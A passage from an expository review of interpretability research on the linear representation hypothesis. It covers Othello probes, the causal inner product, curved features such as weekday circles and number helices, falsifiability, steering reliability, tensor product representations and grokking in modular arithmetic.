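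| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Accuracy with the old labels ranged from 62% to 75% across the layers. With the new labels, it reached 99% about halfway through the network.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when st = 1 and white when st = −1. If the network stores s and t along two directions, a linear probe for colour can only compute

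as + bt + k

for some constants a, b and k, and the result must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways of being black require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which together imply k > 0. The two ways of being white require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which imply k < 0. No constants satisfy all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can do the calculation easily, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe did so.

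This also explains why the original linear probes scored 75% despite having learned almost nothing about colour. Slightly more than half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 74%.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation vector at each layer. Over 1,000 positions, changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 prediction errors per position, compared with 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with the nonlinear method. Removing a disc gave 0.02 errors per position. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, reports probe accuracies within about 0.1 percentage points of theirs.

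Two details weaken the result a little. The linear probes on an untrained network scored 34% to 37%, which is worse than calling every square empty, so we can learn little from this control about how much of the board is linearly readable without training. Also, in the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions there, so it may use both this representation and some simpler method.

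### How risky was the test?

People who knew the evidence disagreed beforehand about whether the representation was linear. Nanda, who learned of the discussion only later, reports second-hand that Chris Olah had registered a prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation, and that Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original paper, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Nanda had also leaned towards a linear representation of simpler features, but took the successful nonlinear edits as moderate evidence against it.

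As Nanda describes it, Olah's prediction implied that some linear features existed, but it did not specify which ones or how accurately a probe should read them.

A failure to find a linear representation would have been harder to interpret. Nanda thought that a nonlinear representation would have overturned many beliefs about how networks work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah names the exchange between Li and Nanda as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. He adds that unless features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, it is "back to the drawing board". But nobody had said how long to search before concluding that no linear representation existed. Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours. If he had found nothing in that time, a supporter could have replied that he had not yet found the right labels. Strong evidence against linearity would have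 required showing that later layers used a nonlinear representation of the board.

### Discovery or rescue?

One can argue that the new labels were a rescue of the hypothesis after a failed test. Li and colleagues chose black and white, the labels any player would choose, before they examined the network, and linear probes failed on them. Supporters of the hypothesis then changed the feature until the probes succeeded. This is always possible in principle, because any quantity that a nonlinear probe can compute becomes "linear" if one picks suitable ingredients and calls those the features. The activations still encode the colour of every disc nonlinearly. The claim that networks store all their features as directions therefore holds only if colour was never a feature of this network, and the main reason for thinking it wasn't is that it has no direction.

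Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance. Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

However, there were good reasons to accept the new labels. The same change worked for all 64 squares, and it made the account simpler, since a linear probe now did slightly better than a nonlinear one. The rules of the game independently support the change, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. The idea came from a neuron inside the network, not from a search for labels that worked. The new labels also explained why the first probes had failed, and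 they led to findings that had played no part in choosing them. For example, some attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, attended only to the player's own moves, while others attended only to the opponent's. Wattenberg, who had expected the opposite, co-wrote the paper that reported the linear result.

The second reading is more convincing for this network, because an ad hoc redefinition would have made the probes succeed and probably done nothing else. But the editing experiment supports it less than people often assume, because the nonlinear method changed the predicted moves almost equally well. Successful editing shows that the network uses its representation of the board, and the evidence for linearity is that one fixed direction per label was enough.

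It is unclear how far the Othello result extends. The board needs two directions per square, or 128 in all, and the network's layers have 512 dimensions, so it had room to store the board without superposition. Researchers could use the rules of Othello to see that "mine" is a more natural feature than "black", but they have no complete list of rules for a language model. One small network passed a risky test, but the prediction was so loose that a failure would not have refuted the linear representation hypothesis.

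### What linearity means at a model's output

The Othello experiments did not show why networks would represent features as directions. Nanda and colleagues suggested that matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily pick out the features it uses, and left a full explanation to others. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "folk wisdom" and described giving up on whether it was true and asking what it meant instead.

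The answer is in a paper by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Researchers had been using "linear representation" for three different things: a direction shared by pairs of words such as king and queen, a property that a linear probe can read, and a property that someone can change by adding a vector. Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected at a model's output. There, the model compares its final activation vector λ(x) for a text x with an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so

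log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

*Counterfactual pairs* are pairs of words that differ in one concept and nothing else, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the difference between the two words' output vectors points in the same direction, g, for every pair, then λ(x)·g determines whether the model favours the female or the male word and, up to a positive factor for each pair, how strongly. A linear probe can read this value.

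By the same equation, steering the model by adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If v·g is positive, female words become more likely relative to male ones. If v is also perpendicular to the direction for English versus French, the relative probability of "king" and "roi" does not change.

These results depend much less on the angles between vectors than they might seem to. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation vector by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every product λ(x)·γ(y) and every prediction unchanged. For example, a suitable A turns the perpendicular output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The similarity between two concept directions therefore means nothing until someone decides how to measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis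 Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more broadly that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues propose to measure angles so that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as language and gender, come out perpendicular. They call the result the *causal inner product*. For two concept directions g and g′ they compute it as

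⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The formula assumes that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this measure, the direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it become the same vector. Other inner products satisfy the same conditions, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing between them.

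In the language model LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that the differences within counterfactual pairs were more parallel than those between random pairs. This supports the assumption that the differences share a direction, which the theorems rely on but do not prove. The evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling the space by its covariance can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Language and gender could therefore easily have turned out perpendicular even if the theory were wrong.

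### Why training might produce directions

Jiang and colleagues go a step further in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) and derive linear structure from training itself. They describe text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts and give two arguments. The first resembles older explanations of why word vectors form analogies. Training pushes the model's log-odds towards those in the data. Suppose that, in every context, the data favour "queen" over "king" by exactly as much as they favour "woman" over "man". A model that matches the data must then satisfy

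λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(x) · (γ(woman) − γ(man))

for every x. If the vectors λ(x) point in enough different directions to span the space, the two differences must be equal. Real text will rarely meet this condition exactly, since "queen" also appears in writing about chess and bees.

Their second argument does not need the condition. Many settings of the weights can fit the same data, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours some of them over others. Jiang and colleagues prove that this bias also leads to linear structure when the activation vectors stay fixed and the output vectors are trained. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proves under the same restriction that gradient descent makes the differences between the model's scores match the log-odds among the words that do follow a given context. In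 a real model, the activation vectors also change throughout training.

A larger gap between these proofs and the experiments is that the proofs apply only to the last layer, while probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues, who list this mismatch as an open problem, point out that both Park's and Jiang's proofs rely on the formula that turns the last activation vector into probabilities. In one study of traits such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Several nonlinear layers separate that point from the output, and the proofs don't cover what happens before them. They also don't cover the Othello board, because "mine" and "yours" are not alternative next moves, so there is no pair of output vectors to compare.

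### Counting facts in the training data

None of this work predicts which features will be linear in a given model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a model represents a factual relation linearly depends strongly on how often the facts appear in the training data.

Consider the relation between musicians and their instruments. Let s be a model's activation vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". The model gets from one to the other through many nonlinear steps. Merullo and colleagues asked whether a single matrix W and vector b could approximate them for every musician:

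o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, then used these to edit the vector for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is the relation's *causality* score, and they counted a relation scoring above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear. This claim is about a relation between two vectors, which is different from claiming that a single feature has a direction. But the map starts from a middle layer, where the proofs do not apply.

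For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, researchers counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subjects counted alone and 0.59 for objects counted alone. Relations tended to become almost perfectly linear above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B.

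A threshold like this gives a quantitative prediction, because anyone who can count the pairs in OLMo-7B's training data can say which relations should be linear without examining the model. In the OLMo models the rule held at different stages of training, and relations with common enough pairs were very likely to be linear even at the earliest checkpoint. But Merullo and colleagues derived the thresholds from the same measurements they describe, which is closer to fitting than to prediction. The threshold varies fourfold across three models, and no formula gives its value for other models. Some relations also become linear below the threshold.

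They ran a stricter test in the opposite direction, using measures of linearity to estimate how often a name appeared in the training data. They fitted the estimator on one model and applied it to another trained on different data. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count, with margins of error mostly around 0.1.

| Estimate | From linearity | From the model's confidence and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
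|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Objects, OLMo | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject–object pairs, GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject–object pairs, OLMo | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Only the first row shows a large improvement. Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared about 27,000 times in GPT-J's data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Merullo and colleagues describe the results for pairs, the count that best predicts linearity, as barely better than the baseline.

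The linear representation hypothesis did not imply any of these numbers. It includes no claim about frequency, and although Jiang's first argument depends on statistics of the training data, it gives no threshold. Frequency may not be the cause either, because models also answer questions about common facts more accurately, and accuracy and linearity usually rise together. In one exception, OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but the relation's causality score was only 44%, and its pairs co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model had learned these facts in some way that the linear approximation did not capture. Merullo and colleagues propose manipulating training data to reach specific frequencies. If researchers raised the count for star names and constellations above 1,000 and held the other relations fixed, they could use the threshold to predict,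 before training, a causality score above 0.9.

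## Curved features and the problem of falsifying linear representation

Research on the Othello network showed that one set of features is represented as directions. In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished the *strong form* of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are represented this way, from the *weak form*, that some are. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, and several groups have proposed counterexamples since 2024.

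### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A place's position on a map is probably reducible, because it splits into latitude and longitude. To find candidates, they grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the points that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order.

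They then tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers took the activation vector at the word "Monday", moved its position on the circle to another day, and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 had the same circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

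A circle may be a single two-dimensional feature, an angle, or a set of one-dimensional features that lie in a ring. In the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, the circle of months came from correlations between twelve yes-or-no features, one for each month, and the input contained no angle. A linear decoder recovered the twelve features with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

They suggest checking whether the arrangement reflects which features are active together. In a second experiment, they trained a network to give the relative positions of pairs of American cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still arranged them as a map. It kept 93% accuracy when the researchers preserved only the two coordinate directions, and fell to 22% when they removed them. Here the network had learned the coordinates because it needed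 them for the task.

This check is harder to apply to language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle still appeared in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to a hidden variable that also governs how often each month occurs with other words. For example, "snow" is more common near "January" and "February" than near "July". A circle among words that never occur together therefore doesn't show that the model has learned an angle.

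If the model stores an angle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, and the model should use the angle in its calculations. Testing these two predictions would help decide between the readings.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, investigated the first question, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation vector at a steady speed around the weekday circle in layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes, but its experiment altered a layer close to the output, which left few later layers to sharpen the differences.

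Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle stores time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found a similar shift of at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

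Prompts that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. When a prompt said that a flight left sometimes on one day and sometimes on another, the vector usually stayed near one day's direction and moved inwards. This is roughly how a one-dimensional feature should behave, with its length showing how strongly the property is present. The researchers admit that the result may not apply to other curves, because weekdays are discrete. A continuous property such as colour would be a better test.

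*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, instead of going round the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The machinery relies on periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a period of 12.

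This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because changing the point on the circle would change which month enters the sum. But it weakens their conclusion that the circle is "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The weekday circle now looks more like seven overlapping directions than one angle, so it is a poor counterexample to the strong form.

### Positions stored by size

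A stronger counterexample comes from a much simpler network. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and has to store the whole sequence in a single vector. They expected that vector to have a separate subspace for each position. The widest networks worked this way, but the narrow ones used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by magnitude along those directions.

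Suppose the first token has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, and let A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A then becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The first entry is the largest, so the network outputs A. It receives its own output as the next input and subtracts 1 × A, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). Now B is the largest, and after subtracting it the network can output the final A. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

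No direction in this example represents "the third token is A". The digits of the first entry record where A occurred, and the second entry adds no information because the two always sum to 1.11. A linear probe can only set a threshold on the first entry, and no threshold separates the values ending in 1 from those ending in 0.

To test each hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues changed stored tokens and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence.

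| Assumed way of storing the sequence | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Token vectors scaled by position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The failures of the other methods are stronger evidence than the success in the last row, which is inconclusive alone because that method also works on wide networks that do have separate subspaces. The first two methods look for subspaces that do not overlap, so they could miss features in superposition. But in networks of width 64, linear and nonlinear probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed, while a probe that removed one token at a time succeeded almost perfectly. The subspace search can work at this width, since it found separate subspaces in networks that did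 not receive their own outputs as inputs.

This refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Such a code can only be read in a fixed order, which suits repeating a list but little else, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers, the design behind current language models.

### Numbers on a helix, characters on a curve

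Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They model the activation vector for a number a as

h(a) = a·c₀ + Σ [cos(2πa/T)·c_T + sin(2πa/T)·d_T]

where the sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and c₀ and all the c_T and d_T are fixed vectors. The first term is a straight line and each period adds a circle, so together they form a kind of helix. The circles are useful for addition because they handle carrying. On the circle of period 10, the number 7 is seven tenths of the way round. Adding 5 means going another half turn, which ends at 2, the last digit of 12.

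The researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced the vector for its first number with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. For comparison, they repeated the test with the different number's real vector, a version of that vector keeping only the nine main dimensions of variation, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

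| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main dimensions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula would not fit just any data. On the last three tasks, the original helix did worse than the nine main dimensions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may store numbers in other ways too.

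*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed case. Text with a fixed line width, such as an old email, has a line break wherever the next word would not fit. To predict the break, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives only tokens. In one prompt with a 50-character limit, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted a line break.

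The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. Yet a linear probe predicted the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, which many researchers would take as evidence of a direction for the count. Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the activations within those dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line between "called" and "aluminum".

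Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single direction would not work, partly because 150 counts spaced far enough apart to be distinguishable would need a very long line, and the model repeatedly rescales its vectors, which removes differences in length.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this with an attention head, which multiplies two vectors together. If each quantity were a single number, the product would grow with both and would not peak near the limit. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of points so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the product greatest just before the line is full. The head's weights perform this rotation, which raises the cosine similarity between the best-matched count and width vectors from about 0.25 to close to 1.

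This is better evidence for a curved feature than the weekdays are, because the count takes many values in order and the researchers traced how the model uses the curve. But they also describe the curve using ten dictionary directions, each active over a range of counts. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together reconstruct the curve closely. A supporter of the strong form can therefore call these ten directions the features.

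Similar replies are available in all but one of the cases.

| Case | Apparent feature | Features that would restore directions |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months | An angle | Each day or month, or a sine and a cosine |
| Numbers | A position on a helix | The number itself, plus sines and cosines |
| Character count | A position on a curve | Ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 |
| Order in small recurrent networks | The token at each position | None known |

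The formula for the helix shows how easy this is. It is already a sum of fixed directions multiplied by properties of the input, as the hypothesis requires, if cos(2πa/10) counts as a property. The Othello researchers made a similar change from "black" to "mine", but they had independent reasons for it.

### The falsifiability argument

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, as most researchers use it, is not yet a scientific hypothesis. Their argument has four premises:

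1. A scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation.
2. Most work that appeals to linear representation relies on the weak form, that some features are directions.
3. The weak form doesn't specify which features, so a supporter can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some".
4. Favourable examples do not settle it either, because evidence about one feature, dataset or model may not carry over to the next.

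"Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is therefore not a well-defined question. This matters because the number of new papers that mention the hypothesis by name rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, and many of them use it to justify linear tools without testing it.

The second premise is the most doubtful. The Othello network alone establishes the weak form, taken literally. But someone who trains a sparse autoencoder to understand a model needs a stronger claim, because the method would miss most of what the model represents if only a few features had directions. These researchers assume that most important features are directions, and they fall back on the weak form when a counterexample appears. Their assumption is falsifiable, but nobody has stated it clearly.

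The third premise is right, and the open meaning of "feature" makes the problem worse. A critic who finds a curve must show that the supporter could not describe it with other features. Some definitions also require the directions to match concepts that people recognise. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a sparse code with nearly perpendicular directions does not guarantee this. In their tests of sparse autoencoders on image models, standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a direction's activity could be predicted from written descriptions.

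The fourth premise goes too far if it means that examples can never support a general claim. If researchers drew 100 features at random and found that 95 were linear, they could reasonably infer that most of the rest are linear too. They can't do this yet because there is no list of a model's features to draw from, and the published examples are features that somebody thought worth looking for.

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with claims about one feature at a time. A researcher first fixes the model, the layer, the data, the feature and the amount of error to allow. If y(x) is the correct value of the feature for input x, the feature is linearly represented when some matrix W and vector b satisfy

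average of ℓ(Wh(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where ℓ measures the error and ε is the tolerance. This covers only whether the feature is *readable*. A separate claim is that the model *uses* it, which requires an intervention on h(x) to change the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

These conditions make each claim testable, but the first is weaker than it looks. A linear classifier can easily separate seven points on a circle, because each lies furthest out in its own direction. The day of the week would therefore pass, although the same survey lists it as a counterexample. So would the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, unless the tolerance were very strict. Of the four cases, only the narrow recurrent networks clearly fail. The definition tests whether a linear probe can read a feature, not whether the network stores it along a direction.

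The remedy also limits what each result can show. "Layer 15 of this model linearly represents sentiment in these film reviews" can be wrong, but it implies nothing about layer 16 or about politeness. A thousand such results would make a useful catalogue, like physiologists' catalogues of receptive fields, but no single failure would count against the catalogue as a whole. A general theory would need a rule that predicts which combinations of model, layer, feature and data will pass. The link between linearity and word frequency described earlier is a start, but it covers only factual relations in a few models. Lee and colleagues list the lack of such a rule as an open problem.

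### When a readable feature does not steer

The distinction between reading a feature and using it matters for steering. Researchers typically make a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on answers that lack some trait from the average on answers that show it. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of such vectors varies greatly from one input to another, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

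*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which reviews the same experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, reports that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant share of inputs. Part of the cause was a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which persisted despite balanced training data. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the problem seems to come more from the datasets than from either model.

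At the last layer, adding a vector shifts the log-odds between two words equally for every input, so the variation must come from the layers between the intervention and the output. Those layers are nonlinear, so a model could store a trait along one direction and still respond differently to the same added vector in different contexts. Alternatively, the average difference may be a poor estimate of the direction, or the trait may have no single direction. Unreliable steering doesn't refute the strong form, but it makes a few successful demonstrations weak evidence for it.

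The opposite mistake is to assume that a network uses a structure because researchers can find it. Researchers can see both the circle in GPT-2 and the time-of-day shifts around the weekday circle, but neither seems to serve the function its shape suggests. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the claim that a feature is present in the activation vector to the claim that it explains the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the bottom.

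### Proposed successors

The smallest change to the hypothesis is to allow features with more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own nearly perpendicular subspace. If so, dictionary directions should form groups, with strong overlaps inside each group and weak ones between groups. They used this prediction to find the circles, but they found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they do not know why. The revision also gives researchers the freedom to choose how many dimensions each feature has.

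Other proposals try to derive the shape of a representation. Karkada and colleagues start from a regularity in text: how often two months appear together depends only on the number of months between them. A table of such frequencies has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place each time. The main patterns of variation in any table like this are waves, and the slowest pair of waves gives month j the coordinates

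(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

These are twelve points on a circle. If word vectors mainly reflect the strongest patterns in the table, and the slowest waves are among them, the months must form a circle. Similar reasoning predicts a smooth curve for historical years and explains why a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities. The predicted shapes matched those in large language models.

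This is closer to Laughlin's work on the fly's eye than anything in the original hypothesis, because the prediction comes from statistics of the environment that researchers can measure without looking inside the network. The circles were already known, so the basic result is a retrodiction. The theory also describes the shape of a representation but not how a network uses it, as the model that adds months in base 10 shows.

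A related idea explains why the character-count curve twists. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarity between two points fell with their distance along it, became negative, and then rose again. The count vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same pattern. Chris Olah predicted such ripples before Liv Gorton observed them in the curve detectors of an image classifier. This is one of the few geometric predictions in the field that came before the observation.

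The most ambitious successor addresses a different weakness. A plain sum of concepts cannot represent order, because the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same three numbers. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, revive an older idea, the *tensor product representation*, in which a network combines each item (the *filler*) with its place in a structure (the *role*). If f is the vector for a filler and r the vector for its role, the representation is

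h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, and W and b turn the sum of these tables into an activation vector.

They fitted this formula to networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences. When they replaced the real vectors with the formula's, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to produce sentence vectors and over 60% in three large language models. They also used one fitted formula to build linear probes, sparse autoencoders and edits to activations that worked about as well as the usual versions.

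Some of these results would also follow from a simpler theory. Suppose a network had an unrelated direction for every combination, such as "1 in second place" and "5 in second place". Changing the second number from 1 to 5 would still shift the vector by the same amount in every sequence, so analogies between sequences would work just as well. As Zhang and McCoy acknowledge, this version would need a great many directions and would not capture how they are related. On the filler-role account, they are related, so a researcher who knows the vectors for "chef" and for the object role should be able to calculate the direction for "chef" as an object without fitting the formula to any sentence with that combination. Testing this prediction would distinguish the two theories. So far, the tests use sequences and sentences with a fixed structure, and the researchers chose the roles by hand.

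The account also covers the recurrent networks that store the order of tokens by magnitude. In the simplified example, each token is a filler and each role is a single number (1, 0.1 or 0.01). Zhang and McCoy's method for reading out a filler with a linear map is guaranteed to work only when the role vectors are linearly independent, and three single numbers cannot be linearly independent. The formula explains why wide networks can give each position its own subspace and why linear probes fail on narrow networks. It does not yet predict the width at which a network switches between these two ways of storing order.

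## Universality in networks trained on group arithmetic

Universality is hard to test in language models because nobody has a list of the features they might share. Small algebraic tasks largely avoid this problem because mathematicians have already listed the basic patterns that an algorithm for them could use. The networks are also small enough for researchers to try to read the weights as an algorithm and to check every possible input.

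The network receives two elements of a *group*, a and b, and has to output their combination. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. Examples are the hours on a clock under addition, and the ways of rearranging five cards, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The rule must be associative, one element must leave all the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.

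### Adding on a circle

In arithmetic modulo 5, the numbers start again at 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. One way to calculate this is to add angles on a circle, as some language models do for ordinary sums. If the five numbers are 72 degrees apart, 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. These angles add up to a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 2.

A network can store each position as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and combine two positions with the identities

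cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It can then score each candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus and k is the *frequency*, which sets how far apart successive numbers are on the circle. At frequency 1 they are 72 degrees apart, and at frequency 2 they are 144 degrees apart. The scores for 3 + 4 are as follows.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
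|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but the two together separate it much more clearly from the wrong ones. The separation matters more when the modulus is large. With a modulus of 113 and frequency 1, the two nearest wrong answers score 0.998.

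Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network relied on only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). That small number is more telling than the presence of waves, because any function of the numbers modulo 113 is a sum of waves at 56 frequencies and a constant. Cosines of the predicted form at those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse, and removing everything else from the scores reduced its loss by 70%.

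The network also showed *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Accuracy on new sums jumped after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to examine earlier snapshots of the network, and found that it had been building the algorithm gradually since about pass 1,400. They could not have predicted when the jump would come. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and used this explanation to predict two new effects, which they then observed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when its training continues on too little data.

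### From rotations to representations

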